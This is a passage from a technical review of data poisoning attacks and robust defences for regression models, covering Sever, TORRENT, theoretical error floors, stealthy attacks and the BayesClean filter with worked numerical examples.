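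A small trusted set can also fail because honest data are noisy. In the earlier example of house sales, the false prices raised the predictions by only about 1% on average. Suppose honest prices typically differ from the correct predictions by 15%. The average error over m trusted sales then has a standard error of 15%/√m, which is 3% for 25 sales. The defender would need about 900 trusted sales to reduce it to 0.5%, which would put a 1% error two standard errors from zero. Identifying the records that caused the error would take even more data.

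## Sever and the algorithms with proofs

Coordinated poisoned records, like those of Koh and colleagues, all pull the fit in the same direction. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) describes a filter that searches for this common pull, and proves a limit on the damage that does not grow with the number of input variables.

### From gradients to scores

A record's gradient describes how its error would change if the weights changed slightly. For the squared error it equals, apart from a constant factor, the residual times the inputs. This is the pull that Huber's loss caps only in part. A model with d weights has d numbers in each gradient. Sever uses them as follows:

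1. Fit the model to all the records.
2. Compute every record's gradient at the fitted weights.
3. Subtract the average gradient from each.
4. Find the direction in which these centred gradients spread out most. This takes one standard matrix computation, the top singular vector.
5. Score each record by the square of its centred gradient's component in that direction.
6. If the scores add up to no more than clean data would produce, stop. Otherwise draw a random threshold between zero and the highest score, delete every record that reaches it and return to step 1.

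Steps 1 to 5 work with any model that has gradients, including neural networks. In their experiments, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues simplified step 6 by deleting a fixed share of the highest-scoring records in each round and stopping after a fixed number of rounds.

On the six points, where the false record has one of the smallest residuals, Sever gives these scores:

| Record | Residual | Residual × input | Score |
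|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −2.13 | −2.13 | 5.8 |
| (2, 2) | −1.00 | −1.99 | 4.5 |
| (3, 3) | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.2 |
| (4, 4) | 1.26 | 5.05 | 26.8 |
| (5, 5) | 2.39 | 11.96 | 148.3 |
| (20, 0), poisoned | −0.66 | −13.29 | 175.5 |

The false record has the highest score. Deleting it and refitting gives y = x.

The result follows from the third column, because the products of residual and input always add up to zero at a least-squares fit. The five clean records contribute 13.29 in total, so the single false record must contribute −13.29. If there are two copies of (20, 0), each contributes half of the negative total needed to balance the clean records. Each copy then scores only 45, while the honest record (5, 5) scores 154, so Sever deletes the honest record.

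### Why harmful poison leaves a trace

The same balance holds in data sets of any size. If the poison has moved the fit, the clean gradients no longer average zero, and the poisoned gradients must cancel them. At a poisoning rate of 5%, there are 19 clean records for each poisoned one, so the average poisoned gradient must be 19 times as large as the average clean gradient and point the opposite way. At 20%, it need only be four times as large.

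Suppose the clean gradients have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and the poison has pushed their average to 0.5 in one of them. If 5% of the gradients are poisoned, those must average −9.5 in that direction to cancel this. They alone add 0.05 × 9.5², or 4.5, to the variance, which rises from 1 to at least 5.7. Conversely, if the variance is below 2 in every direction, the clean average can be no further from zero than about 0.24. In general, poison that this test does not detect can shift the average by an amount of the order of √ε, which is 0.22 at a poisoning rate of 5%.

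Sever measures gradients along one direction rather than by their length, which matters when a model has many inputs. With 500 inputs and gradients whose components are independent and standard normal, a clean gradient has a length of about 22.4, give or take 0.7. A poisoned gradient displaced by 5 in a single direction has a length of about 22.9, which is within the normal range. If 5% of the records share this displacement, however, they more than double the variance in that direction. A filter based on length has to tolerate displacements that grow with √d, where d is the number of inputs, so it can guarantee little once the poisoning rate exceeds roughly 1/√d.

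### The guarantee and its assumptions

In Sever's main theorem, the attacker may inspect the clean data and replace any share ε of it. The theorem assumes that the clean gradients have variance at most s² in every direction, whatever the weights. With probability at least 9/10, Sever then stops at weights where the true average gradient is no larger than a constant times s√ε, plus any error from the training itself.

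The proof depends on the random threshold, which makes a record's chance of deletion proportional to its score. As long as the spread is abnormal, the poisoned records account for at least half of the total score, so each round deletes, on average, at least as many poisoned records as clean ones. Chance can still lead to more clean records being deleted than poisoned ones, so the proof allows for the loss of up to 11 records for every one the attacker has falsified. It also requires two thirds of the records to remain, so the proof as written only covers poisoning rates up to about 3%.

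In linear regression, a small average gradient means the weights are nearly right, provided the inputs vary enough in every direction. The regression version of the theorem therefore assumes this variation. It also assumes that the noise is independent of the inputs and has bounded variance, and that the average fourth power of the inputs is bounded. Under these assumptions, the error in the weights is of order √ε.

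Poisoned points can also make Sever's filter less reliable by pulling the fitted weights away from the true ones. The further the fitted weights are from the true ones, the more the clean gradients spread out, and the harder it is to distinguish the poisoned gradients from them. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues deal with this by running Sever repeatedly and searching a smaller region of weights each time.

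The regression theorem requires about d⁵/ε² records, where d is the number of inputs and ε is the poisoning rate. With 500 inputs and a rate of 5%, that is about 10¹⁶ records, ignoring constants. The experiments used a few thousand, so the theorem does not guarantee their results.

### Tests on synthetic data and drug design

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues tested Sever with ridge regression on two data sets. The first is synthetic, with 500 independent normal inputs, 5,000 training records and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The second comes from the ChEMBL database and is used to predict how strongly molecules act on a protein. It has 410 inputs, 3,084 training records and 1,000 test records.

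The attack in the Sever paper added a group of nearly identical records that cancelled the relationship in the clean data, so that ridge regression would set all its weights to zero. The paper then adjusted two settings of the attack until it got past the five competing defences. Four of these defences worked like Sever, but each scored records by a different measure: distance from the average inputs, loss, gradient length or centred gradient length. The fifth was RANSAC, which the paper gave an advantage by reporting the lowest test error among all its fits.

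With false records equal to 10% of the clean ones, the results on the drug data were:

| Model | Test MSE | Increase over clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean data | 1.23 | – |
| Sever | 1.42 | 15% |
| Best alternative | 1.51 | 23% |
| Worst alternative | 2.33 | 89% |

Sever did best, though only modestly better than the best alternative. It started to outperform the others at about 1.5% false records on the synthetic data and 5.5% on the drug data. Most of the alternatives did worse than no defence because they deleted mainly genuine records, which increased the proportion of false records in the remaining data. With only a few false records, every method did better than the model trained on clean data, apparently because the drug data contained some natural outliers.

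Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues also tuned the attack's two settings to do as much harm as possible against Sever, and the error stayed fairly small. This is a limited test, because an attacker who knows the defence could place every false record freely. The conditions also favoured the defender, since all the filters were given the number of false records and deleted twice that many over four rounds, and the strength of the ridge penalty was set using clean data.

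A test on the Enron spam data shows why several rounds are necessary. With 3% false emails and two rounds, Sever's error reached 13.5%, compared with 3% on clean data. Some false emails had gradients of zero because the distorted classifier classified them correctly. Once Sever had deleted the others, the classifier misclassified these, so their scores rose. A third round brought the error down to 7.4% or less.

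### TORRENT: false outputs only

The first proofs for this kind of filtering covered an easier problem. *Robust Regression via Hard Thresholding* (Bhatia, Jain and Kar, 2015) analysed TORRENT, which runs the same loop as TRIM but starts from all the records. The paper traces the idea to Legendre, who in 1805 advised discarding equations whose errors were too large to accept and solving the rest.

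In the analysis of TORRENT, the attacker sees all the data and the true weights but can falsify only outputs. TORRENT recovers the true weights exactly if the honest records contain no noise and the data meet a condition that limits leverage. In any direction, the squared inputs of any group as large as the trimmed share must add up to less than about 41% of the total for any group as large as the remainder. The six-point data violate this condition badly, because the square of the input at 20 is 400, while the squares of the other five add up to 55.

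For normally distributed inputs, Bhatia and colleagues prove that the condition holds if TORRENT trims less than 1/65 of the records, or about 1.5%. In practice, TORRENT worked with far more false outputs than the theorem covers. In a test with 50,000 inputs and about 40% false outputs, a variant of TORRENT was more than 20 times as fast as the best competing solver.

### False inputs as well

*Efficient Algorithms for Outlier-Robust Regression* (Klivans, Kothari and Meka, 2018) gave the first polynomial-time method with a guarantee against an attacker who falsifies both inputs and outputs. Polynomial time means that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The method's objective is essentially the same as TRIM's, but its proof bounds the error over *all* the clean data, which TRIM's theorem does not.

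Such a bound needs an assumption about the inputs, and they show that without one no meaningful guarantee is possible. They assume hypercontractivity, which means that for every weighted sum z of the inputs

average of z⁴ ≤ C² · (average of z²)²

with the same constant C. This prevents a few records from carrying most of the information about any weight. The method also requires that a certain kind of short algebraic proof can establish the inequality, which is true of normal distributions and many others. The guarantee covers poisoning rates up to a constant divided by C².

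The rare gene variant satisfies the assumption only if C is large. Let z be 1 for carriers and 0 for everyone else, and let q be the share of carriers. Both averages equal q, so the inequality requires C² to be at least 1/q. The guarantee can then cover a poisoning rate of at most a constant times q. If 1% of the patients carry the variant, the guarantee covers a poisoning rate on the order of 1% at best, because a few false carriers can outnumber the real ones.

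The algorithm by Klivans and colleagues has an excess MSE of order √ε, which no method can improve on under their assumptions. It is a sum-of-squares method, a type that Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues describe as needing a lot of computation.

Stronger assumptions allow smaller errors. Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart (2018), in *Efficient Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Robust Linear Regression*, assume normally distributed inputs and noise. If the inputs are also independent with a variance of 1, the average of y·x, the output times the inputs, equals the true weights, so the task is to estimate an average from poisoned data. Like Sever, their filter looks for a direction with too much variance. It then deletes records beyond the point where there are more of them than a normal distribution allows. The first estimate's error grows with the size of the weights, so the method repeats the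 procedure on the residuals. The final error is of the order of σ·ε·log(1/ε), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

Bakshi and Prasad (2020), in *Robust Linear Regression*, fall between these two. They again assume hypercontractive inputs, as *RobustLDS* (2026) notes in its review of the field. Adil, Błasiok and colleagues (2026), in *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples*, compare several of these methods on normally distributed data. The table adds Sever and TORRENT, and omits constants and logarithms in the number of records:

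| Method | Main assumption about clean data | Order of the error | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORRENT (false outputs only) | No small group dominates any direction | Zero if there is no noise | d |
| Sever | Limited fourth powers of the inputs | √ε | d⁵/ε² |
| Klivans and colleagues | Hypercontractive inputs | σ√ε | d²/ε² |
| Bakshi and Prasad | Hypercontractive inputs | σε^(3/4) | d²/ε² |
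| Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart | Normal inputs, known covariance | σε·log(1/ε) | d/ε² |
| The same, covariance unknown | Normal inputs | σε·log(1/ε) | d²/ε² |

The rates describe how the error shrinks as the poisoned fraction of records, ε, becomes very small. They don't rank the methods at realistic values of ε. At ε = 5%, √ε is 0.22, ε^(3/4) is 0.11 and ε·log(1/ε) is 0.15. ε·log(1/ε) becomes the smallest of the three only when fewer than about 2 in 10,000 records are poisoned, and each rate also has its own unknown constant.

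### The price in data and computing time

The covariance of the inputs describes how much each input varies and how the inputs vary together. A filter needs this covariance to determine how much spread is normal in each direction, and for d inputs the covariance has about d²/2 separate entries. With d = 500 and a poisoning rate ε of 5%, d/ε² is 200,000 records, while d²/ε² is 100 million.

Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart give evidence that, with many inputs, fast robust methods need more records than slow ones to reach the same error. Their result covers statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through averages of chosen functions. These included all the robust methods for many inputs that had recently appeared. With noticeably fewer than d² records, such an algorithm either takes an impractical number of steps or has an error of at least the order of √ε on some data sets. A method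 with unlimited computing time would need only about d/ε² records to bring the error down to the order of σε.

Adil and colleagues try to avoid the problem with a fast algorithm that needs about d/ε⁴ records. Its error is on the order of σ√(εκ), where κ is the condition number, the largest variance of the inputs in any direction divided by the smallest. The algorithm works only if the poisoning rate ε is below a constant divided by κ. Two nearly identical columns can easily push κ above 100, which limits the poisoning rate it can handle to around 1% at most. The algorithm saves data only when d/ε⁴ is smaller than d²/ε², which at a 5% poisoning rate requires more than 400 inputs.

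They offer evidence that the restriction on κ is not just a weakness of current algorithms. When κ is too large for the poisoning rate and records are scarce, they know of no fast method that provably does better than setting every weight to zero. Their lower bound suggests that beating that trivial answer by a wide margin needs at least about ε²κ²d or ε²d² records, whichever is smaller. This result and the one from 2018 each apply to a broad class of fast algorithms, but not to all of them.

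### A floor under every method

Even unlimited data and computing time cannot completely remove the effect of poison. In one possible world, A, honest outputs scatter around a line with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ. In another, B, the true line has the same slope but lies higher by Δ. At any given input, the honest outputs in the two worlds follow bell curves of the same shape, with centres Δ apart.

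In world A, the attacker adds false records wherever curve B is higher than curve A, just enough to fill the difference. In world B, the attacker does the same wherever curve A is higher. The recorded outputs then follow the upper outline of the two curves in both worlds. The data therefore have the same distribution, and every method must give the same answers in both. The lines are Δ apart, so the error is at least Δ/2 in at least one world.

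The number of false records depends on how much the curves overlap. The part of one bell curve that lies outside the other is

V = 2Φ(Δ/2σ) − 1

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal value is below t. The attacker has to add V false records for every clean one, so V is the ratio p/n. At a poisoning rate of 5%, p/n is 0.0526. Solving for Δ gives 0.132σ, and every method has an error of at least 0.066σ in one of the two worlds.

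| Poisoning rate | p/n | Unavoidable error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 0.013σ |
| 5% | 5.3% | 0.066σ |
| 10% | 11.1% | 0.14σ |
| 20% | 25.0% | 0.32σ |
| 30% | 42.9% | 0.57σ |
| 40% | 66.7% | 0.97σ |
| 49% | 96.1% | 2.06σ |

The floor is proportional to σ because wider bell curves overlap more. If the noise doubles, the attacker can move the line twice as far with the same number of false records. Without noise there is no floor, so TORRENT can recover the weights exactly.

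The unavoidable error is slightly higher when the lines have different slopes. If the input is normally distributed with variance 1, the same calculation gives an error of 0.083σ in the slope at a poisoning rate of 5%. The lines differ most at extreme inputs, so the attacker has to put a larger share of the false records there.

Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response*, give the best possible error for normally distributed data, up to a constant factor:

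σ(√(d/N) + ε)

The first term comes from having only N records and shrinks as more arrive. The second is the floor, which more data do not reduce. An estimator that maximises "regression depth" achieves this rate. It chooses the line whose positive and negative residuals are as evenly balanced as possible however one divides the inputs, but it is impractical to compute when there are many inputs. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025) extends the analysis to records with different chances of being false, as when a company trusts some suppliers more than others.

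Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues ask whether reliable inputs would reduce the minimum achievable error. In their model, the attacker can choose any false output, but every record has the same chance ε of being falsified, whatever its input. The attacker therefore cannot concentrate on extreme inputs. If there is only one input variable, a defender can fit only the records where it is large, because a given error in the output changes the slope less there. The error in the slope then goes to zero as the number of records grows, even at a constant poisoning rate.

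The gain is small in practice. It divides the second term by √log(Nε²/d + e), where e ≈ 2.72. This divisor is only 2.8 with a million records per input and a rate of 5%. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues give evidence that no fast algorithm can achieve even this gain when there are many inputs. If the attacker can choose which records to falsify, the old floor applies again. For the constant term, the floor applies even if the attacker cannot choose, because two parallel lines are equally far apart at every input.

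### Why the measured damage is larger

The floor is far below the damage in the experiments. If the errors were normal, the median model's clean error of 8.49 in the warfarin test would correspond to a σ of about 10.6 mg a week. At a poisoning rate of 20%, the floor would then be 3.4 mg, or 11% of the median dose. The attack by Jagielski and colleagues changed half of the doses by 139% or more, mostly because the model had no defence.

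Even with a defence in place, error rose by more than the calculation with two parallel lines implies. When p/n is 10%, the implied increase in MSE is about 1.6%, assuming that the clean model's error is all noise, but Sever's error on the drug data rose by 15%. When p/n is 20%, the implied increase is about 6%, while TRIM's worst result was an increase of 139%.

Real errors and inputs often have heavier tails than a normal distribution. If a defender knows only that the clean gradients have a standard deviation of 1, then 5% of them could be 4.5 from the average. The defender couldn't distinguish false records placed there from clean ones, and they would shift the average by 0.05 × 4.5, or about 0.22. Under a normal distribution, fewer than one clean value in 100,000 lies that far out, so the false records would stand out. Heavy tails raise the unavoidable error from the order of ε to the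 order of √ε, where ε is the fraction of poisoned records.

With many inputs, it is harder to tell how much spread to expect in clean gradients. The drug data have 410 inputs and 3,084 clean training records. If the clean gradients were normally distributed with a variance of exactly 1 in every direction, the largest variance measured in a sample of that size would still be about (1 + √(410/3,084))², or 1.86. Poison can go undetected within this margin. The floor calculation leaves the margin out because it assumes the defender has unlimited data.

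Real data also violate the assumptions behind the proofs. Rare categories break hypercontractivity, and nearly duplicate columns raise the condition number. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues point out that gradients in practice often have a very large spread in a few directions and a small spread in many others. Sever first examines the direction with the largest spread, and its guarantee depends on the size of that spread, which may be large even without poisoned data.

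The last part of the gap comes from limits on computing time. The methods that come closest to the floor have to search through more possibilities than any computer could check, so a defender uses a faster method with a weaker guarantee. TRIM's bad starts on the six points are a small example.

### When half the data are poisoned

The unavoidable error grows without limit as the poisoning rate approaches 50%. At 50%, there is one false record for every clean one, so the attacker can fabricate a second data set that fits another line, however far away, as consistently as the clean data fits the true one. The genuine half then can't be identified from the data, so the best breakdown point a regression method can have is about 50%.

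Bhatia and colleagues make the same argument for an attacker who can falsify only outputs. The attacker picks any other set of weights and changes half of the outputs to what those weights predict. A trusted set of clean records could identify the correct weights, because it would fit only one of the two sets. Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart mention methods that respond to a poisoned majority by returning a short list of candidate models and leaving the choice to someone with other information.

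*Adaptive Hard Thresholding for Near-optimal Consistent Robust Regression* (Suggala, Bhatia and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that recovers the true weights from a large enough data set even when almost all the outputs are false. The limit does not apply here because the errors do not depend on the inputs, which Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues class as oblivious corruption. Such errors cannot imitate a second line with a different slope, because the attacker would have to know each record's input to calculate its false output.

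## Attacks built to look ordinary, and BayesClean

Most of the attacks described so far aimed to do as much damage as possible, which tends to put false records far from honest ones. In January 2026, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues published an attack that avoids this, along with a defence called BayesClean. They tested the attack against Huber's loss, TRIM, Sever, Proda and DUTI, using data on loans, heart disease, Boston house prices and the energy use of appliances. *Indiscriminate data poisoning against supervised learning*, a doctoral thesis completed in December 2023, had already described both ideas (Carnerero Cano, 2024).

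### Trading damage for stealth

The attacker chooses the false records that maximise

α · damage − (1 − α) · conspicuousness

Damage is the model's MSE on clean data. With α = 1 the attacker cares only about damage, and stealth matters more as α falls towards 0. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested the defences at α = 1, 0.3 and 0.1.

They measure how conspicuous a false record is relative to the line that fits the clean data. The penalty is lowest for false records whose distance from that line is about one standard deviation of the honest residuals. If the honest errors are normally distributed, about a third of honest records lie farther from the line than that, so a false record at this distance doesn't stand out.

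The attacker knows the clean data but does not need to know the defence, because the attacker optimises the attack for a defender who fits an ordinary model to all the records. A defence that fails against this attack therefore fails even though the attack was not designed to defeat it.

TRIM can fail even when the attack isn't penalised for being conspicuous. In one synthetic example, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues only limited how extreme the false values could be. TRIM removed several honest records and none of the false ones, and its line was farther from the clean line than the one fitted without a defence.

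### Defence gain

To compare the defences, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues use the defence gain:

gain = 100% × (E₀ − E₁) / E₀

E₀ is the test error of the undefended model trained on the poisoned data, and E₁ is the test error with the defence. A gain of 50% means that the defence halved the error, and a gain of −100% means that it doubled it. The gain is negative when the defence increases the error. A filter can do this by deleting useful honest records, or by deleting a larger proportion of the honest records than of the false ones, which raises the share of false records in the remaining data.

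The measure is lopsided when an attack does little harm. If a stealthy attack raises the error by 5%, even a perfect defence has a gain of only 4.8%, while a bad one can have a negative gain of any size. The gain also does not show how close the defended model comes to a clean one. If an attack raises the error to 50 times the clean level, a defence that halves it has a gain of 50%, but the error is still 25 times the clean level.

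### Results for linear models

Without a defence, the error rose with α, so the attacker did pay for stealth with damage. The defences produced the following results:

- **Damage only (α = 1):** TRIM, Sever and Proda mostly did well at low poisoning rates and worse at high ones. Some defences helped only below about 15% and did harm above that.
- **Stealth with some damage (α = 0.3):** The existing defences gave poor protection overall.
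- **Mostly stealth (α = 0.1):** Most defences had a negative gain.

Huber's loss did badly at all levels of stealth on every data set except appliances. DUTI usually did well, but it had a small set of trusted records that the other defences lacked. It did poorly on Boston house prices, where the trusted set contained only eight records. A linear model with 13 inputs and a constant can fit eight records exactly in many different ways, so those eight could hardly show which training records were wrong.

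The settings put TRIM, Sever and Proda at a disadvantage. These defences must be given the number of records to remove, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues set it to 40% of the data throughout because they tested poisoning rates of up to 45%. At a poisoning rate of 7.5%, removing 40% of the data deletes at least 35% of the honest records. When the attack does little harm, that loss alone could make the gain negative. At a rate of 45%, one in twelve of the remaining records would be false even if every removed record was false.

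Proda was also at a disadvantage because it used random groups of five records to save computing time. The four data sets have between 13 and 88 inputs, and five records cannot determine a linear model with that many weights, so these tests do not show how Proda performs with large enough groups.

### Poisoning rates from 7.5% to 45%

At 45%, almost half of the training records are false. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues consider rates this high realistic for fleets of sensors that share a flaw. Their argument is weaker for data from many unrelated contributors, such as the 59 in the warfarin study.

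The attack replaced clean records in up to six batches, each about 7.5% of the training set, so the experiments did not test poisoning rates of 5% or less. The good results at the low rates tested suggest that conspicuous attacks would also be manageable at 5% or less. The tests do not show whether a defence would be worth using against stealthy attacks at those rates.

### How trimming can help the attacker

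In a synthetic test with one input, TRIM failed to remove some of the false records once the poisoning rate exceeded about 24%, even though it was given their exact number. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suspect masking was the cause.

A simple calculation shows how this works. Suppose that honest records scatter around the true line with a standard deviation of σ, and that a share ε of all records are false and lie a distance D above it, spread over the same inputs as the honest ones. Least squares then moves the line up by εD. The average squared residuals are:

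- honest records: σ² + ε²D²
- false records: (1 − ε)²D²

The two are equal when

ε = ½ · (1 − σ²/D²)

The false records' average error falls to that of the honest ones at a poisoning rate of 48% if they lie 5σ above the true line, 37.5% if they lie 2σ above it, and 28% at 1.5σ. False records within σ of the line never have a larger average error than the honest ones, at any poisoning rate. False records with extreme inputs pull the fitted line further towards them, so fewer are needed. In the six-point example, one false record in six was enough.

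Carnerero Cano defines the "poisonability" of a model as the number of false records needed to reach this point, and derives it for linear regression. Most defences assume that the data contain fewer false records than this.

TRIM can fail well before the averages cross, because it ranks individual records. When ε = 20% and D = 1.5σ, for example, least squares moves the line up by 0.3σ, which leaves the false records 1.2σ above it. About a quarter of the honest records, or 20% of all records, lie farther from the line than that, so TRIM removes only honest records if it starts from this fit and is given the true rate.

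Almost three quarters of the records TRIM removes lie *below* the line. Without them, the next fit shifts upward, to about 0.51σ, and TRIM then removes even more records from below. The process ends at about 0.62σ, twice the distance without a defence. The test MSE rises from 1.09σ² to 1.39σ², a defence gain of −27%.

Starting TRIM from different selections and keeping the fit with the lowest loss would not solve this, because the wrong selection has a lower loss than the correct one. The selection TRIM ends with has an average squared error of about 0.59σ², while the correct selection, all the honest records, has σ².

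A defence also had little room to improve on the undefended line, which is off by 0.30σ. At a poisoning rate of 20%, the noise floor means that every method has a worst-case error of at least 0.32σ.

At a rate of 5%, the same calculation gives a shift of only 0.075σ without a defence, which raises the MSE by 0.6%. With TRIM, which again removes only genuine records, the MSE rises by about 1.1%. Both effects are too small to matter for the average prediction, but a few false records concentrated in a small group of cases could still distort predictions for that group.

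### Neural networks

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues repeated the tests on the loan and heart disease data using neural networks with two hidden layers, of 32 and 8 units. They knew of no earlier study of optimised poisoning attacks on neural networks for regression.

Without a defence, the networks had larger errors than the linear models. Most defences again did badly when the attacker aimed for stealth, and on the loan data they did worse overall than they had with linear regression.

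In tests by Müller and colleagues, some false records had almost no effect on a neural network, but only because the attack had placed them in isolated clusters. When an attacker optimises the false records against the network itself, its flexibility can let it fit them in regions that matter for its predictions.

### BayesClean

BayesClean estimates how far an ordinary record should lie from the prediction, instead of assuming a number of false records. It uses Bayesian linear regression, which represents uncertainty about the weights as a probability distribution. The analyst starts with a broad distribution, the prior, and the data narrow it to the posterior.

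In the notation of Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, the noise in the outputs has variance 1/β and the prior variance of each weight is 1/λ. With X for the table of inputs and y for the outputs, the posterior has covariance Σ = (βXᵀX + λI)⁻¹ and mean βΣXᵀy. For a record with inputs x, the predicted output has the variance

σ²(x) = 1/β + xᵀΣx

The first term is the noise in the data. The second is the uncertainty about the weights, which is larger for unusual inputs. BayesClean works as follows:

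1. Estimate β and λ from all the records.
2. Calculate the posterior, then a prediction and a standard deviation σ(x) for every record.
3. Accept the records within c₁ standard deviations of their prediction, flag those between c₁ and c₂ for inspection, and reject the rest.
4. Train the final model on what remains.

Poisoning affects step 1 because the method learns the noise level from the data. If β were fixed, additional records could only narrow the predictions. But the estimate of 1/β is roughly the sum of the squared residuals divided by the difference between the number of records and the number of weights that the data determine. False records that don't follow the same line as the honest ones increase the residuals, so 1/β and the width of the predictions grow with the poisoning rate.

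The width therefore adjusts to the data, whereas TRIM always removes the same number of records. BayesClean also needs no trusted set. The cut-offs stay the same for every data set and poisoning rate. The experiments used c₁ = 0.5 and c₂ = 1.5 and deleted the flagged records as well, so only c₁ affected the result.

### Where BayesClean did better

BayesClean's gain was steadier than that of TRIM, Sever and Proda, and sometimes grew with the poisoning rate. It beat most of the other defences when more than 20% to 30% of the records were false, including when the attack was stealthy. In the synthetic test, it still removed the false records when they made up 30% of the data, while TRIM failed at that rate.

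At low poisoning rates and against conspicuous attacks, BayesClean was only competitive with other defences. DUTI also did well on most of the data sets, so a defender with a suitable trusted set may have less need for BayesClean.

BayesClean used its linear model to filter the data before the neural networks were trained. It was competitive in most cases and most useful against stealthy attacks at high poisoning rates. Some of the gains were negative, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues conclude that defending neural networks for regression needs more research.

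### The cost of a narrow cut-off

A cut-off of half a standard deviation is very strict. If the data is unpoisoned and the errors follow a bell curve, only 38% of records lie that close to their prediction, and BayesClean would delete the other 62%. The user does not have to guess the poisoning rate, but the fixed cut-off in effect assumes a very high one.

It is also well suited to the attack used in these tests. The attack's penalty for conspicuousness steers false records towards a distance of one standard deviation from the clean line, well outside BayesClean's limit. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues designed both, and their attack does not account for BayesClean. An attacker who knew the limit could keep the false records closer to the line.

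The earlier calculation can be extended to estimate the effect. The table shows how far the predictions move from the true line when 20% of the records are false, TRIM knows this rate and BayesClean uses c₁ = 0.5:

| Distance of false records from the true line | No defence | TRIM | BayesClean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5σ | 1.00σ | practically 0 | 0.68σ |
| 1.5σ | 0.30σ | 0.62σ | 0.27σ |
| 0.57σ | 0.11σ | 0.26σ | 0.30σ |

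At 5σ and 1.5σ, BayesClean removes every false record, but the fitted line recovers only partly. The filter also removes most of the honest records and keeps only those closest to the distorted line, so a new fit stays near that line. This small change in the fit may help explain why BayesClean's gain was so steady, since it limits how much the filter can help or hurt.

At 0.57σ, BayesClean keeps all the false records but deletes almost two thirds of the honest ones, so the false share of the remaining data rises from 20% to 41% and the error is larger than with no defence. The absolute damage is still modest. An attacker who stays inside the cut-off can do only limited harm, as long as the false records have ordinary inputs.

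With extreme inputs, the second term of the variance works in the attacker's favour. It widens the tolerance for records whose inputs are unusual, and these are the records that pull hardest on the fit. In the six-point example, leaving the prior out of account, the estimated noise has a standard deviation of 1.82:

| Record | Size of residual | Limit at c₁ = 0.5 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2.13 | 1.02 | Remove |
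| (2, 2) | 1.00 | 1.01 | Keep |
| (3, 3) | 0.13 | 1.00 | Keep |
| (4, 4) | 1.26 | 0.99 | Remove |
| (5, 5) | 2.39 | 0.99 | Remove |
| (20, 0), poisoned | 0.66 | 1.28 | Keep |

The false record has the widest limit of all six and passes easily. The final line has a slope of −0.14. Its MSE on the clean records is 2.94, compared with 2.57 for least squares without a defence. Six records are too few for a fair test, but the link between leverage and tolerance holds for data sets of any size.

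Carnerero-Cano and colleagues describe a band around the predicted value μ, but their printed formula accepts a record if |y| ≤ |μ + c₁σ|, which is not such a band. With μ = 2, σ = 1 and c₁ = 0.5, it accepts an output of 0, which is two standard deviations from the prediction, but rejects an output of 2.6. They probably meant |y − μ| ≤ c₁σ, the rule behind both tables. If the experiments used the printed formula, the results are for a different filter from the one described, and that filter would also keep the false record at (20, 0).

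### Independent evidence and newer defences

No independent group appears to have published a test of BayesClean by October 2026. Work in another field does support the finding that stealthy attacks defeat filters based on residuals. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) studies world models, which predict the next state of an environment from its current state and an action. On a simulated pushing task, a detector based on prediction errors caught 40% of the poison from an aggressive attack, with false alarms on 6% of clean data. It caught 8% of the poison from a stealthy version, barely more than its false-alarm rate.

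Another Bayesian method removes far fewer honest records than BayesClean's cut-off implies. *Generalised Robust Bayes for Joint Inference of Model and Contamination* (2026) estimates the model and the amount of contamination together. On California house prices with 20% injected records, one version removed all of the injected records and 5% of the honest ones. An isolation forest, a general-purpose anomaly detector, removed the same number of records in total, but these included just 51% of the injected records and 17% of the honest ones.

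The method overestimated the number of injected records by about a fifth, so it discarded those honest records too. It found every injected record, which suggests that they were easy to distinguish from honest ones under its model. The result is therefore closer to those from tests with conspicuous poison than to those from tests with stealthy attacks.

In some applications, even a false record has a correct output. One example is a learned index, a database structure that uses regression to predict where a key is stored. The output is the key's position in the sorted list, so an attacker who inserts a key also moves every larger key by one place. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2026) finds that inserted keys can increase lookup time by up to 1.6 times. These keys lie next to legitimate ones, which makes them hard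 for Huber's loss and RANSAC to handle. The paper gives an upper bound on the damage but leaves defences to future work.

Attackers can also poison a dataset using only genuine records. In *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025) steer a Bayesian model towards a chosen posterior by deleting some true observations and copying others. Deleting even a few records can have a large effect, as in the star data, where removing the four giants reverses the sign of the least-squares slope. A filter that removes suspicious copies still cannot restore the deleted records.

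That attack required the attacker to specify the whole posterior. Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026), in *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, need only the quantities the attacker wants to change, such as the average value of one regression weight. They give each record a weight of 0 if deleted, 1 if kept and more if copied. A small increase in a record's weight changes the posterior average of a quantity h by

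Cov(h, log-likelihood of the record)

The covariance, taken over the posterior, is positive when parameter values that make h larger also make the record more probable. In the experiments, deleting a few observations could reverse a decision based on the model.

The attacker in this work knows the data, the prior and the model, and the defender's preferences when the target is a decision. A defender has the same information and can use the attacker's calculation as an audit. Naveiro and colleagues point out that it can show how robust a Bayesian decision is. If the decision depends on a few records, the defender can check where they came from before acting. The audit covers only the records still in the file, so to detect deletions the defender needs a separate account of what the data should contain, such as a supplier's log of every measurement sent.

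## Attacks on chosen predictions: backdoors in regression models

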